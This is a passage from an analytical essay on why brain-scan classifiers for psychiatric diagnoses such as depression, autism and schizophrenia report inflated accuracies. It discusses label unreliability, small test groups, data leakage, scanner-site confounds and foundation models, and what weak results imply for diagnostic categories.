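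Better measures would also help distinguish some of the scenarios. As the measures improved, accuracy would level off at 76.5% with noisy labels and at 62.5% with a hidden subgroup. It would rise to 100% for both a real category and a continuum cut in half, so accuracy would not distinguish those two.

A researcher could distinguish a continuum from a real category with a weak measure by checking where the errors fall. On the continuum, the classifier correctly classifies 50% of people at the median, 65% of those one standard deviation from it and 79% of those two away. If the category is real and the measure is weak, errors needn't depend on severity, though they might, since a severe case may show up more clearly on a scan. People without a diagnosis therefore provide the better test. On a continuum, the classifier does worse with people just below the cut-off than with people who have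 hardly any symptoms. It's hard to see why that would happen if depression were a distinct condition that none of them had.

Clinicians don't judge severity exactly, which makes repeat diagnoses much less informative than they appear in the table. If two clinicians' impressions of severity have a correlation of 0.43 and each diagnoses the half of patients they judge more severe, their kappa is 0.28, the same as in the noisy-label world.

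A third diagnosis doesn't help distinguish a real category from a continuum. If there is a real category and each clinician is wrong 23.5% of the time, all three will diagnose depression in 23% of people and all three will rule it out in another 23%. Each of the six possible two-to-one splits will occur in 9%. The continuum gives the same percentages, so Dawid and Skene's method would give an error rate of 23.5% even if the category didn't exist.

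A real category can be distinguished from a continuum only with more clinicians for each person. Four clinicians would split evenly on 19% of people if the category is real and 22% on the continuum. The difference is clearer with ten clinicians. If the category is real, they would split five-five on 5% of people, and exactly two of the ten would give the diagnosis for 15%. On the continuum, these figures would be 10% and 9%, because so many people are near the middle. Boberg and colleagues had far more than ten doctors for each case, but only nine cases.

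These calculations also assume that the tests' errors are independent. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that this assumption fails if every test is more sensitive in severe cases, as is very likely with psychiatric interviews.

Repeated labels can also show whether people disagree because a case is confusing or because they apply different standards. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test in which labellers judge each other's labels. If disagreement depends mostly on the case, the paper treats the labels as attempts at one shared answer. If it depends mostly on who is judging whom, each labeller may have a consistent answer of their own.

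Chew and colleagues used data in which four people had labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, then reviewed the labels two months later. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, errors varied much more between sentence pairs than between labellers. When they counted only labels that the labellers themselves later rejected, nearly all the variation was between labellers. So the apparent source of the errors depended on how errors were defined. The estimates of how much people differ are rough because there were only four labellers.

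A hospital could run the same test on its clinicians. A clinician who always requires severe impairment before diagnosing depression would stand by those decisions months later, so it would be strange to call them slips. But a result in favour of one shared answer would show only that the clinicians share a concept, and they could share "odd-date disorder" just as easily.

### Can a classifier be more valid than its labels?

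The philosopher Anna van Oosterzee thinks this uncertainty undermines the whole project of predicting diagnoses. In *AI and mental health* (2024), she calls these classifiers "expert mimicry" systems because developers train them to return the DSM diagnosis a psychiatrist would have given. In her view, that diagnosis describes the symptoms but predicts little about prognosis or treatment, so a patient who gets it from a program is no better off. She argues that developers can remove random mistakes from a dataset but can't fix its low validity this way, so a supervised model "cannot be more valid than its training data".

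This is not true in general. When clinicians' errors are random, a classifier can learn the pattern behind their decisions without learning the errors, as the previous section showed.

Psychologists have tested a version of this on people by fitting an equation to a judge's decisions and then letting the equation decide in the judge's place, which they call bootstrapping. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies of judges, including doctors, loan officers and teachers. On the whole, the equations predicted outcomes better than the judges they were built from.

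The explanation is in how they break down a judge's success, which they measure as the correlation between the judgements and the outcome. Leaving out one term, it is

judge's correlation = G × R<sub>e</sub> × R<sub>s</sub>

where G is how closely the judge's rule resembles the best rule, R<sub>e</sub> is how well the available information predicts the outcome, and R<sub>s</sub> is how consistently the judge follows their own rule. An equation is perfectly consistent, so its correlation is G × R<sub>e</sub>. If G is 0.8, R<sub>e</sub> is 0.6 and R<sub>s</sub> is 0.7, the judge reaches 0.34 and the equation 0.48. The missing term covers anything useful that the judge notices and the equation leaves out, so judges sometimes win.

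The psychiatric evidence is thinner. In one of the studies, 29 clinicians used profiles from a personality questionnaire to judge how neurotic or psychotic patients were. The equations did better than the clinicians by 0.02 in one set of profiles and worse by 0.05 in another. The study used the patient's actual diagnosis as the outcome, so it couldn't have shown that an equation was more valid than a diagnosis. Kaufmann and Wittmann found that bootstrapping did better when researchers had an objective outcome to compare with.

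Van Oosterzee's argument is stronger when the category itself is at fault. If the DSM puts two illnesses under one name, and scans of both differ from healthy scans in the same way, a classifier can fit that label without separating them. If the threshold of five symptoms is arbitrary, a perfect classifier will reproduce it exactly. Averaging over thousands of clinicians removes their disagreements, but not the errors they share because they use the same manual.

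As an exception, a classifier can predict recovery better than the label it was trained on if the diagnosis covers a hidden subgroup with a detectable condition. A classifier trained on the broad label then ends up flagging only that subgroup, although nobody labelled its members separately. Suppose that the subgroup makes up a quarter of patients, and that 80% of its members would recover on a certain drug, compared with 30% of the other patients. A doctor who knew only the diagnosis would expect 42.5% of patients to recover, while the figure for those the classifier flagged would be 80%.

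### Can high accuracy validate a diagnosis?

Van Oosterzee would reply that nobody could know they had found such a group. A classifier that detected a true disease process would disagree with many of the labels, because some people with the diagnosis wouldn't have the disease and some people without it would. Each disagreement would count as an error, so a classifier that matched clinicians' diagnoses more closely would score higher. To find out which was better, researchers would need a second set of labels based on the underlying mechanism, which she calls an "underlying truth" set, but they don't know the mechanism for psychiatric disorders. Methods that reveal which features a classifier uses don't solve this, because researchers still couldn't tell whether those features had anything to do with the illness.

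This seems right as a point about accuracy alone. A classifier can reach 100% accuracy on the continuum or on odd-date disorder, even though there is no category behind the label in either case. Low accuracy can't refute a diagnosis by itself either, although van Oosterzee puts less weight on this point. The noisy-label and hidden-subgroup worlds both contain a real condition, yet classifiers score poorly in them.

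But she sets too strict a standard when she concludes that classifiers trained on diagnoses can't be validated until the mechanism is known. Robins and Guze's follow-up and family studies don't require knowing the mechanism. Researchers could apply the same tests to a classifier's output by comparing patients with the same diagnosis, to see whether those it flags differ from the rest in the course of their illness or in which drugs they respond to. Van Oosterzee accepts this kind of evidence elsewhere in her paper, where she suggests checking predictions of suicide attempts against later attempts.

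If symptoms lie on a continuum, the patients the classifier flags would be more severely ill on average, and severely ill patients often fare differently. Researchers would therefore have to compare flagged and unflagged patients with equally severe symptoms, and assign the drug at random if the claim is about treatment. A clear difference in outcomes would then show that the classifier had found something useful beyond severity. It wouldn't show a zone of rarity between the two groups, so it would bear more directly on utility than on validity in Kendell and Jablensky's strict sense.

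### Learning from the people a classifier gets wrong

Hedderich and Eickhoff propose that clinicians examine the people a classifier misclassifies. They consider this more important than switching to algorithms that tolerate noisy labels, because it could improve diagnoses as well as classifiers.

The clinicians might find something different in each of the four worlds. With noisy labels, a perfect re-examination would overturn the labels of 45% of the people the classifier seemed to get wrong, compared with 10% of those it seemed to get right. On a continuum, many of the errors would be borderline cases. With a hidden subgroup, every misclassified person would have the diagnosis. With a weak measure, the clinicians might find nothing in common among the errors and would be tempted to invent a pattern. They should therefore also examine people the classifier got right, without knowing which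 people those are.

Greene, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes*, did a large study using cognitive test scores instead of diagnoses. They trained classifiers to tell from brain activity whether somebody had scored high or low on each of 16 measures. Using the best scanning condition for each measure, the classifiers were right 68% of the time on average. When the researchers repeated the training 100 times with different subsets of people, the classifiers were consistently right about most people and consistently wrong about a smaller group. Classifiers for similar tests also tended to be wrong about the same people.

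The smaller group consisted of people whose scores didn't fit their background. The classifiers had partly learned a profile of the typical high scorer, including social and clinical characteristics, so they misclassified low scorers who matched it and high scorers who didn't. A depression classifier could likewise learn a profile of the typical psychiatric patient and misclassify people whose diagnosis doesn't fit it.

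Greene and colleagues also trained classifiers only on the people the original classifiers got wrong. These did worse than chance on everybody else, but better than chance on the corresponding group in a second dataset. Some of this follows from how the researchers formed the groups, so it is weaker evidence for two kinds of brain than it seems. Anyone whose scan resembles those of people with the opposite label will end up among the errors, so a classifier trained on the errors will learn the original pattern in reverse, and the reversed pattern will hold wherever the original one does. Even in the weak-measure world, a patient with a healthy-looking scan would be misclassified every time. The link between the errors and people's backgrounds is more convincing, because it gives a reason for the errors that researchers can check.

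### Giving up the single true target

Some recent work assumes that there is no single right answer to recover. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that people construct every ground truth in machine learning by choosing what to measure, which categories to use and whose judgement to trust. One of their examples is a classifier that sorted images of the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When its developers merged the types into five, a new classifier reached 92%. Which set of categories is right depends on what the map is for. A team choosing where to land a rover might need only five types, or might need a distinction that the merger removed.

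Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results on each. They argue that more data would not make this unnecessary, because no amount of data removes the choices involved in building a ground truth. For depression, a developer could train and test the same classifier on interview diagnoses, billing codes and questionnaire totals. If its accuracy were 75% on one set of labels and 60% on another, a paper that reported only one figure would be misleading.

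Their argument that people constructed the labels doesn't show that nothing exists behind them. Radiologists also have to choose how to outline a tumour, and they disagree about it, but the patient has a tumour either way. People could have constructed a psychiatric label whether it weakly measures a distinct condition or divides a continuum.

Yang (2026), in *Negative Ontology of True Target for Machine Learning*, makes the stronger claim that the true target does not exist in the real world "as a universally accessible object". In what Yang calls democratic supervision, experts and non-experts contribute several targets, each of which is inaccurate and captures only part of what matters. The developer uses all of them for training and evaluation and treats none as the authority.

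The words "universally accessible" matter here, since a disease that nobody can detect is different from one that doesn't exist. Yang also says that a developer may adopt the assumption even when a true target does exist. The main practical test was finding bicycle lanes, which do exist, in street images, a task Yang approached as a non-expert. A second, artificial test also had an answer to compare with, since Yang counts it as a success that the system eventually came close to the structure behind the data. The proposal is best understood as a way of working when the right answer is out of reach, and it leaves open whether there is a right answer for depression.

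Several imperfect targets are most informative when they are imperfect for different reasons. The obvious targets for depression are not very independent, because the PHQ-9, diagnostic interviews and billing codes all draw on the DSM. If a classifier scored equally well against all three, that could be because they all detect the same illness, or because they share a list of nine symptoms that a committee wrote.

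## Why did the high accuracies of brain-scan classifiers not hold up?

Researchers train these classifiers on two main kinds of MRI scan. Structural scans show the brain's anatomy, such as the thickness of the cortex, its outer layer. Functional scans track blood oxygen, and researchers usually convert them into measurements between pairs of brain regions, known as connectivity, as Kassraian-Fard and colleagues did in their autism study.

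Early, small studies of depression often reported accuracies of 80% or more. *Functional connectivity signatures of major depressive disorder* (Gallo, El-Gazzar and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which the average was 84%. Small studies of schizophrenia averaged about 80%. In 2014 a team that scanned 17 autistic adults and 17 others classified all but one of them correctly.

Accuracies fell as samples grew. In a 2018 competition, 49 teams built classifiers for depression from the structural scans of 2,240 people, and their accuracy on a large test group was between 60 and 65%. Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, report the same pattern across published studies of schizophrenia, depression and ADHD, where accuracy tended to be lower in larger samples. This is odd, because a classifier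 should improve with more data.

### Small test groups

Flint and colleagues investigated the problem using competition data from 934 people with depression and 934 without. A simple classifier trained and tested on this full sample was right 61% of the time. To imitate the small studies, they then drew 1,000 random samples of every size from 4 to 150. Within each sample, they tested a classifier on one person at a time after training it on the rest. Accuracy ranged from 10% to 95% in samples of 20 people and from 35% to 81% in samples of 100.

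The misleading results came mostly from small test groups rather than small training groups. A small study has both, so the researchers varied them separately. When they tested every classifier on 300 people, those trained on only 20 people never scored above 69%, and average accuracy stopped improving at about 30 training examples. When they trained one classifier on 1,254 people and tested it on small groups, its accuracy ranged from 35% to 95% on groups of 20 and from 51% to 79% on groups of 100.

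The arithmetic is the same as for an opinion poll. If a classifier's true accuracy is p and the test group has n people, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a true accuracy of 61%, this is 11 percentage points with 20 people, 5 points with 100 and 1.5 points with 1,000.

Luck lowers a result as often as it raises one, so it can inflate the accuracies across a whole literature only if good results are more likely to be published. Suppose many labs each test a classifier with a true accuracy of 61% on 20 people, and journals accept only results of 70% or more. About 28% of the labs would be published, and their average accuracy would be 74%. If each lab instead tried ten methods and reported the best, the average would be about 77% if the methods' results were independent, and lower in practice because methods tested on the same people tend to make the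 same mistakes. Luck and selection therefore explain much of the inflation, but an average of 84% probably has some other cause as well.

Researchers still use small samples. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Moving Beyond Functional Connectivity*, compared 18 methods on several collections of functional scans, including four autism datasets of 120 to 236 people. Their new method reached 88% in one dataset, compared with 61% for an older method, but that dataset contained only 41 people, some with Parkinson's disease and some without.

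### Leakage

*Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* (Belov, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2024) mentions data leakage as another possible cause. Data leakage is the use of any information from the test group during training, and it can go unnoticed.

Imagine a dataset of 50 patients and 50 healthy people with 19,900 connectivity values each, all of them random numbers. A researcher wants a simpler classifier, so they compare the two groups on every value and keep the 100 that differ most. They split the people into training and test groups only afterwards. By chance alone, the 100 chosen values will differ between patients and healthy people by about 0.6 standard deviations on average. These differences also appear in the test group, because its members' data were used to choose the values. If the values are independent, a classifier that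 combines all 100 will get almost everyone right, even though the data contain no information about the illness.

The remedy is to split the people first and choose the values using only the training group. In this example, accuracy would fall to about 50%. Leakage can also occur when one person has several scans and some end up in each group, since the classifier can then recognize the person. Readers can't tell from a published accuracy whether any of this happened, so it's hard to say how much leakage contributed to the early results.

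### Scanners and hospitals

Few hospitals can scan thousands of patients, so large samples combine data from many hospitals. This avoids small test groups, but scanners differ in ways that affect the measurements, and hospitals recruit different proportions of patients and healthy volunteers. A classifier can therefore detect which hospital a scan came from and use that to predict the diagnosis.

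Belov and colleagues studied this with structural scans of 5,365 people, 2,288 of them with depression, from 30 cohorts (groups recruited by different research teams). The proportion of patients varied widely, with four cohorts containing no healthy volunteers and the largest containing only 25% patients. Based on the published counts, a program that knew only each person's cohort could reach a balanced accuracy of 66% by answering "depression" for everyone in the 16 cohorts where patients outnumbered healthy people and "no depression" for everyone else.

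The researchers trained several kinds of classifier on 152 measurements of each brain and tested them in two ways. In the first, every cohort contributed people to both the training and test groups. In the second, each cohort was entirely in one group or the other, so the classifiers were tested on people from hospitals that were not in the training data. The researchers also repeated both tests after applying ComBat, a statistical method that estimates and removes differences between cohorts in the average and spread of their measurements.

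| Balanced accuracy | Cohorts mixed | Cohorts kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Original measurements | 61–64% | 50–53% |
| After ComBat | 51–53% | 51–52% |

Only the classifiers trained on scans from the same cohorts they were tested on did clearly better than guessing, and even they did worse than the hypothetical program that used only a person's cohort. When the researchers balanced the numbers of patients and healthy people within each cohort, accuracy in the mixed test fell from 61% to 53%. They also trained a classifier to identify the cohort from the scan, and it did this much better than the other classifiers identified depression.

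The previous section described four situations that each led to a balanced accuracy of about 62%. Site differences create a fifth, in which a classifier can reach that accuracy without any information about depression.

Site differences can also produce false discoveries about patients. In the mixed test, classifiers distinguished patients taking antidepressants from healthy people with 72% accuracy, but reached only 56% for patients not taking them. A researcher might have concluded that the drugs, or the more severe illness that led to the prescription, had a detectable effect on the brain. After ComBat, both accuracies were about 53%.

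Belov and colleagues acknowledge that ComBat might remove some real differences between patients and healthy people along with the differences between scanners. That can't fully explain the low accuracy, because the classifiers also did badly in unfamiliar cohorts without ComBat. Scanner differences might have hidden a real signal in those tests, but this problem largely disappears when classifiers are trained and tested within a single cohort. When the researchers did that, accuracy in the bigger cohorts was still only 50 to 55%.

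Gallo and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls in larger samples because the patients are more varied. A small study might recruit similar patients from one clinic, and its high accuracy might be real for those patients. If so, classifiers should have done better in large single cohorts than they did. Dividing the patients by sex, age at first episode or number of episodes also didn't improve accuracy much.

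Flint and colleagues' 61% accuracy may not reflect a real difference, because their data came from two studies with different proportions of patients. In one, 72% of people had depression, and in the other 47% did. Guessing from study membership alone would give a balanced accuracy of about 62%. The researchers checked for scanner effects and found them negligible, so their classifier may not have worked this way, but the similarity between the two figures is still a reason to prefer tests on data from entirely separate hospitals.

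### Functional scans of people with depression

Gallo and colleagues asked whether functional scans would do better. They used two large collections, one with 2,338 people from 25 Chinese cohorts and the other with 1,039 people from 23 cohorts around the world. Within these collections, their classifiers averaged 61% balanced accuracy, compared with 84% in the meta-analysis of small studies. When they trained on one collection and tested on the other, accuracy fell to between 53% and 56%.

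This drop is harder to interpret than the one in Belov and colleagues' study. The two collections differed in the participants' ancestry and in the software used to prepare the scans, and either difference could make a real pattern harder to transfer. ComBat made little difference here, which suggests that the classifiers relied less on site differences. However, accuracy ranged from 48% to 87% across sites.

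To check their methods, the researchers trained the same classifiers to tell men from women. The classifiers were right for 68% of people in the depression data and 81% in the UK Biobank, a large British health study that used the same scanning procedure for everyone. So the scans contain information that these methods can find, and more uniform scanning might raise the accuracy for depression somewhat. The methods were poor at predicting how severe a patient's depression was, with the better of the two explaining only 3.5 to 7% of the variation in severity scores.

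Other large studies of functional scans have had better results. Gallo and colleagues cite a Japanese study across several hospitals with a balanced accuracy of 67 to 69%, and Belov and colleagues cite another multi-site study that reported 81.5%. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the rest, and it would be more convincing if other researchers reproduced it at hospitals whose data were not used in training. For now, the upper limit on accuracy is less certain for functional scans than for structural ones.

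### ADHD and autism

The problem had already appeared in 2011, in the ADHD-200 Global Competition. The organizers provided functional scans and personal information for 973 people, and 21 teams tried to sort them into three groups: no ADHD, the inattentive type, and the combined type, which includes hyperactivity. A University of Alberta team got the highest accuracy, 62.5%, without using the scans, from only age, sex, handedness, IQ scores and the site where each person was scanned.

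Personal information such as sex and recruitment site can help predict an ADHD diagnosis because diagnoses are more common in boys and the sites recruited different proportions of patients. Scans contain some of the same information. Gallo and colleagues' classifiers could often predict a person's sex from connectivity, and Belov and colleagues' could identify the cohort. A scan classifier for ADHD can therefore do better than chance by detecting boys or a particular scanner. To show that scans add something, researchers need to compare their classifier with one that uses only the personal information.

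Autism classifiers have done somewhat better. In a later competition with scans from more than 2,000 people, 146 teams submitted classifiers, and the organizers tested them on data the teams had never seen. They measured the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen autistic person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without autism. The ten best classifiers reached an AUC of about 0.80, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. If the scores of the two groups form bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 72%.

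After the competition, the organizers tested the classifiers on a new European sample, and the AUC fell to 0.72, or a balanced accuracy of about 66%. Accuracy fell even though the teams had every reason to build classifiers that would work on new data, but it remained well above chance. Accuracy also rose steadily with the size of the training group, unlike in Flint and colleagues' depression data, so larger autism samples may improve it further.

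### Deep learning and foundation models

Most of the depression results so far come from fairly simple classifiers and summary measurements, which may miss a complicated pattern that only a more powerful method would find. *Classification of major depressive disorder using vertex-wise brain sulcal depth* (Goya-Maldonado, Erwin-Grabner and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility on structural scans of 7,012 people from 31 sites. It used detailed maps of the cortex's thickness, curvature and fold depth instead of averages for whole regions, and compared a simple classifier with a deep neural network, a model with many layers that can learn complicated patterns.

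On people from sites not used in training, the simple classifier had a balanced accuracy of 53% and the neural network 51%. When the training and test groups both included people from every site, the simple classifier reached 55% and the neural network 58%. Mixing the sites raised the neural network's accuracy more, as would be expected if its extra flexibility mainly helped it learn differences between sites.

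Another approach starts with unlabelled scans. A foundation model learns general patterns from a very large collection, for example by filling in missing parts of a scan, and researchers then adapt it to a diagnosis with a smaller labelled sample. In *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models*, Ye, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared eight such models for functional scans, including two of their own trained on 63,401 recordings. They left each model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output.

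| Diagnosis, compared with healthy people | People in the dataset | Accuracy of the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 696 | 52–60% |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 292 | 51–60% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 230 | 56–76% |

The best model for Alzheimer's disease was the worst for ADHD, at 52%. Some of the variation between models is probably luck, because each test used only a fifth of the people, or about 46 for Alzheimer's disease. The ADHD scans came from the same collection as the 2011 competition. The tasks aren't directly comparable, because competitors had to distinguish three groups and these models only two, but fifteen years of progress hasn't produced an accurate classifier from these scans.

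Ye and colleagues describe all three tasks as "out-of-distribution" because their models had not seen these datasets in the first stage of training. The term could mislead readers, since the final classifier was still trained on other people's scans from the same dataset. Nobody's scans were in both the training and test groups, but scans from the same site could be in both. The ADHD figures could therefore be lower at a new hospital.

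Structural scans gave similar results for autism. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A generalizable structural brain MRI foundation model via dual-priority federated pretraining*, trained a model on 164,707 scans and adapted it to many tasks. Its balanced accuracy was 59.7% for autism, compared with 53 to 57% for six other models. For multiple sclerosis, which causes visible damage in the brain, it was 84%.

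The same model separated healthy people, people with mild cognitive impairment and people with Alzheimer's disease with a balanced accuracy of 98%. That is suspiciously high, because mild cognitive impairment can be hard to distinguish from normal ageing on a scan. The groups may have differed in some other way, such as the scanner used. The result needs checking at separate hospitals too before it is taken as evidence that the method works almost perfectly for diseases with a clear biological basis.

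### Schizophrenia

Schizophrenia classifiers have generalized better than those for depression. In 2018 researchers combined structural scans from five sites of 941 adults, 440 of whom had schizophrenia. Their classifier was right for 76% of people when the sites were mixed. When it was trained on four sites and tested on the fifth, its accuracy was between 72% and 77%, depending on which site was left out. The classifier therefore lost little accuracy at unfamiliar sites, whereas Belov and colleagues' depression classifiers lost nearly all of their advantage over guessing.

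The brain differences in schizophrenia are also larger on average, and include less grey matter in several regions and larger fluid-filled spaces. Treatment or living with the illness may cause part of this, since many patients in such studies have taken antipsychotic drugs for years and these drugs can affect brain volume. Like a classifier that relies on prescriptions in health records, one that relies on these effects may do worse with people who haven't started treatment.

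Distinguishing patients from healthy volunteers is also easier than what psychiatrists have to do. A psychiatrist rarely needs a scan to tell that someone with hallucinations is unwell, but may find it hard to decide between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. The structural foundation model from Yu and colleagues was tested on a task closer to the psychiatrist's, sorting patients into schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and ADHD. Its balanced accuracy was 53%, compared with 33% for guessing. For one of the three diagnoses, it correctly identified only 12% of the patients who had it.

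The model did better on a Japanese dataset with four groups: schizophrenia and related disorders, depression, autism and no disorder. Its balanced accuracy was 66%, compared with 25% for guessing, and it correctly classified at least 60% of each group. But the data came from several sites, and the researchers split them by person, not by site, so the training and test sets could include scans from the same site. Without a test at hospitals not used in training, nobody can tell how much of the 66% comes from the patients' brains and how much from the scanners.

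## Do the weak results count against the categories?

If a scan can barely separate people with depression from people without it, the diagnosis may not pick out a real condition. But there are at least three other possible explanations. MRI scans may be too crude to detect the differences that matter. Many of the labels may be wrong. Or what distinguishes depressed people may lie mostly in their circumstances, or in brain chemistry that these scans don't record. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

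### Four million models

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Biomarkers for Major Depressive Disorder*, Winter, Blanke and colleagues (2024) tried to remove as many of the usual problems as they could. They studied 1,801 people, 856 with current or past depression and 945 without, at two German universities that followed the same procedures and harmonized their scanner settings. Diagnoses were based on a structured DSM interview.

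The scans covered the brain's anatomy, the fibres that connect its regions, and its activity at rest and while people matched pictures of emotional faces. Winter and colleagues also calculated a genetic risk score, which adds up the small effects of many gene variants. They trained and tested 4 million models, and average accuracy ranged from 48.1% to 62.0%. Combining the types of scan didn't help, and neither did dividing people by age, sex, treatment or whether they had recovered. Results were similar within each site and, for structural scans, in another sample of 1,198 people. The 62.0% is the best of many results, so luck probably raised it a little.

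Small test groups and differences between hospitals, which inflated many earlier accuracies, can't account for much here. The low accuracy needs another explanation.

### How much would better labels help?

Winter and colleagues' 2023 preprint estimates how well the classifiers would have done if every label had been right. When the two groups are about the same size, the advantage over guessing is 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, and random label errors multiply it by the square root of kappa. Dividing by that square root reverses the effect. The best single type of data was connectivity at rest, with a balanced accuracy of 61.5%. The researchers assumed a kappa of 0.28, which gives

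corrected advantage = (2 × 0.615 − 1) / √0.28 = 0.23 / 0.53 = 0.43

or a balanced accuracy of about 72%. A vote among several classifiers came out at about 73%.

The published paper says that performance "did not significantly improve" under simulated perfect reliability. That seems to understate the preprint's figures, in which the advantage over guessing nearly doubles. But 72% would still be too low for diagnosis. If 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients had depression, a classifier with 72% sensitivity and specificity would flag 324 people, of whom 72 would be depressed.

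The correction also raises the accuracy too much. It uses a kappa of 0.28 from the DSM-5 field trials, where clinicians didn't use structured interviews. With 0.65, the average kappa for structured interviews, the corrected accuracy is only 64%.

Winter and colleagues' labels were also easier to assign, because they only separated patients from healthy volunteers. With groups of equal size, a kappa of 0.28 implies that about 23.5% of labels are wrong, so more than 200 of the 945 healthy volunteers would belong with the patients. The volunteers averaged 4 on a standard depression questionnaire, compared with 18 for the patients. A few volunteers may have forgotten an earlier episode, but it is hard to believe that 200 did.

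The 64% figure could be too low for two reasons. Kappa doesn't detect mistakes that interviewers share, and the correction changes only the scoring, although cleaner labels might also have trained a better classifier. That training benefit is probably small. By the rule that the sample needed grows with 1 / kappa, 1,801 people with interview labels are equivalent to about 1,170 with perfect ones.

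### Two questionnaires did better than the scans

The participants also filled in questionnaires about childhood maltreatment and social support. Each questionnaire alone predicted the diagnosis with a balanced accuracy of about 70%, compared with 58% for the genetic risk score.

Random errors in the labels would have lowered the questionnaires' accuracy too, so they can't explain why the scans did worse. The questionnaires give another reason to doubt the kappa of 0.28. Applying the same correction to the social support questionnaire raises its accuracy from 70.6% to 89%, and it's implausible that asking people only about their friends and family could detect depression that well.

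The 70% may be inflated, because the same person answers the interviewer's questions and the questionnaire, and someone who is depressed may remember childhood more bleakly. Depression can also lead people to lose friends, so weak support may be a result of the illness. Still, the label is clearly related to something about people's lives that the scans mostly don't detect, which supports the view that researchers have been using the wrong kind of data.

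Predicting depression from childhood maltreatment doesn't show that depression is a distinct condition. Maltreatment raises the risk of many disorders, and it could predict who falls above a cut-off on a continuum just as well.

### Which patients the classifiers got wrong

Winter and colleagues retrained their connectivity classifier 100 times on resampled data and counted how often it misclassified each person. It made fewer errors with patients who had more severe symptoms, but the correlations were weak (−0.15 and −0.20 on two severity scales). It also made fewer errors with patients who took more medication (−0.21) or had been hospitalized more often (−0.10).

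The classifier might be detecting the effects of the drugs. Even if it isn't, both a continuum and a distinct illness could produce this pattern. People without a diagnosis provide a better test, as the example of the four worlds showed. Among the healthy volunteers, errors were more common in those who coped less well with daily life, as one would expect on a continuum. This is only slight evidence for a continuum, because the correlation was just −0.10 and poor functioning isn't the same as mild depression.

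If the category were too broad because it included recovered or mildly ill people, training on a narrower group might have helped. The researchers tried this with the 599 patients with current symptoms and, separately, with the 297 with repeated episodes. The best accuracy was 61.7%, although the smaller samples may have hidden some improvement.

### Seventeen diagnoses in the UK Biobank

In *Opaque ontology*, Easley, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested 17 diagnostic groups from the ICD-10 chapters on mental disorders and on diseases of the nervous system. Their data came from the UK Biobank, whose participants have ICD-10 codes from hospital and general practice records. They matched 5,861 people who had at least one of these diagnoses with the same number who had none, by sex, age and head movement. They then trained over 400 models on structural scans, functional scans or information about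 people's backgrounds.

Classifiers passed the researchers' test for doing better than chance on only two of the 17 groups. One was demyelinating diseases, such as multiple sclerosis, which strip the insulation from nerve fibres. Classifiers identified these from structural scans with up to 68% accuracy. The other was depression, which they identified with 58% accuracy from facts such as education, early life and lifestyle. They also did better than chance for depression using some functional scans, at lower accuracy, but not using structural scans.

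The researchers also trained one model to sort people into all 17 groups and a healthy group, using 59 people from each. It classified 8% of them correctly, compared with the 5.6% expected from guessing.

To show that their methods could work, Easley and colleagues used the same kinds of scan to separate people aged 67 to 70 from people aged 40 to 42. Accuracy was 90% with about 250 people and 94% with about 2,700. They conclude that the low accuracies for diagnoses "reveal limits of the ICD-10 ontology", meaning its system of categories. They accept that inadequate scan measurements or algorithms could also explain them.

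Classification also failed for the neurological groups, apart from demyelinating diseases, although the ICD's chapter on the nervous system consists largely of conditions that nobody disputes. One of them is carpal tunnel syndrome, a trapped nerve in the wrist, which is real even though a brain scan would be a poor way to detect it. If failure is common among undisputed diagnoses, it can't be strong evidence against the disputed ones.

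The test was also much harder to pass for small groups. Each model's average accuracy had to exceed 50% by about 1.7 times the variation between repeated tests. In the smallest group, each test used about 50 people, so accuracy would vary by 7 percentage points by chance, and a model needed roughly 62% to pass. For depression, each test used more than 500 people, so roughly 54% was enough. (The correction for testing many sets of measurements raised both thresholds.) Some of the 15 groups may therefore have failed with accuracies that would have passed for depression.

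Label errors are a better explanation here than in Winter and colleagues' study. The Biobank derives its codes automatically from medical records, and Easley and colleagues warn that the conversion is imprecise. Many people also had several diagnoses, and 39% of the anxiety group had a depression code.

### Can the scans detect a disease at all?

Classifiers can separate forty-year-olds from people nearing seventy using brain scans, which shows that the scans contain plenty of information about ageing, but they may contain much less about illness. Alzheimer's disease is a better comparison because it visibly damages the brain.

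Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models*, trained a foundation model on 5.24 million MRI and CT scans from routine care in Michigan. They added a classifier for Alzheimer's disease, which they trained on one research collection and tested without further adjustment on two others. The areas under the ROC curve were 0.93 and 0.88. If the scores form bell curves of equal width, these correspond to balanced accuracies of about 86% and 80%. The patients in the two outside collections had clear dementia, which is easier to detect than early disease, but the method did work on unfamiliar data.

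A cruder measurement of the same disease gives a much weaker result. Researchers can train a program to estimate age from healthy people's scans, then check whether patients' brains look older than they are. The table below shows the average differences from a 2026 comparison of 2,698 patients with 45,900 healthy people. The last column gives the balanced accuracy each difference would allow, again assuming bell curves of equal width.

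| Diagnosis | Difference from healthy people, in standard deviations | Balanced accuracy from brain age alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.97 | 69% |
| Tobacco use disorder | 0.72 | 64% |
| Schizophrenia | 0.53 | 60% |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.46 | 59% |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 0.45 | 59% |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 56% |
| Autism | 0.06 | 51% |
| ADHD | 0.01 | 50% |

The limit of 69% comes from the measurement, though someone who knew only the brain-age result might think that Alzheimer's disease was nearly as hard to detect as depression. The experience with Alzheimer's disease shows that a better measurement for depression is a realistic possibility, but not that one exists.

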